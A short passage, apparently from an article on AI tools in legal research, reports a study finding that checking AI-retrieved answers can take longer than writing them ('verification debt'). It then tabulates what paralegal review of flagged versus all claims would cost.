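Zhao and colleagues had law students and a paralegal write reference answers, which took two to three hours for a batch of eight questions, or about 15 to 23 minutes each. The researchers expected checking what the AI systems had retrieved to be faster, but it took over an hour per question. The reviewers were judging documents from several search systems, so checking one answer should take less time. Still, a lawyer can't assume that checking an answer is quicker than writing it. Zhao and colleagues warn of "verification debt", in which checking an answer uses up the time saved by generating it.

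To see what an automatic check could save, suppose that a paralegal at C$40 an hour needs five minutes per claim and makes no mistakes:

| Review | Hours | Cost | Contradictions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 135 flagged claims | 11.3 | C$450 | 40 |
| All 1,000 claims | 83.3 | C$3,333 | 50 |

Reviewing only the flags costs about C$11 for each contradiction found. Finding the last 10 takes another 72 hours, at about C$288 per contradiction. For routine research, a law firm might reasonably stop at the flags. C$288 would be cheap for a tenant who could lose a home, but most of the 1,000 claims don't affect the outcome. Before looking at any flags, a reviewer could check the claim that does, such as whether M had to sign, against the current section 574b.
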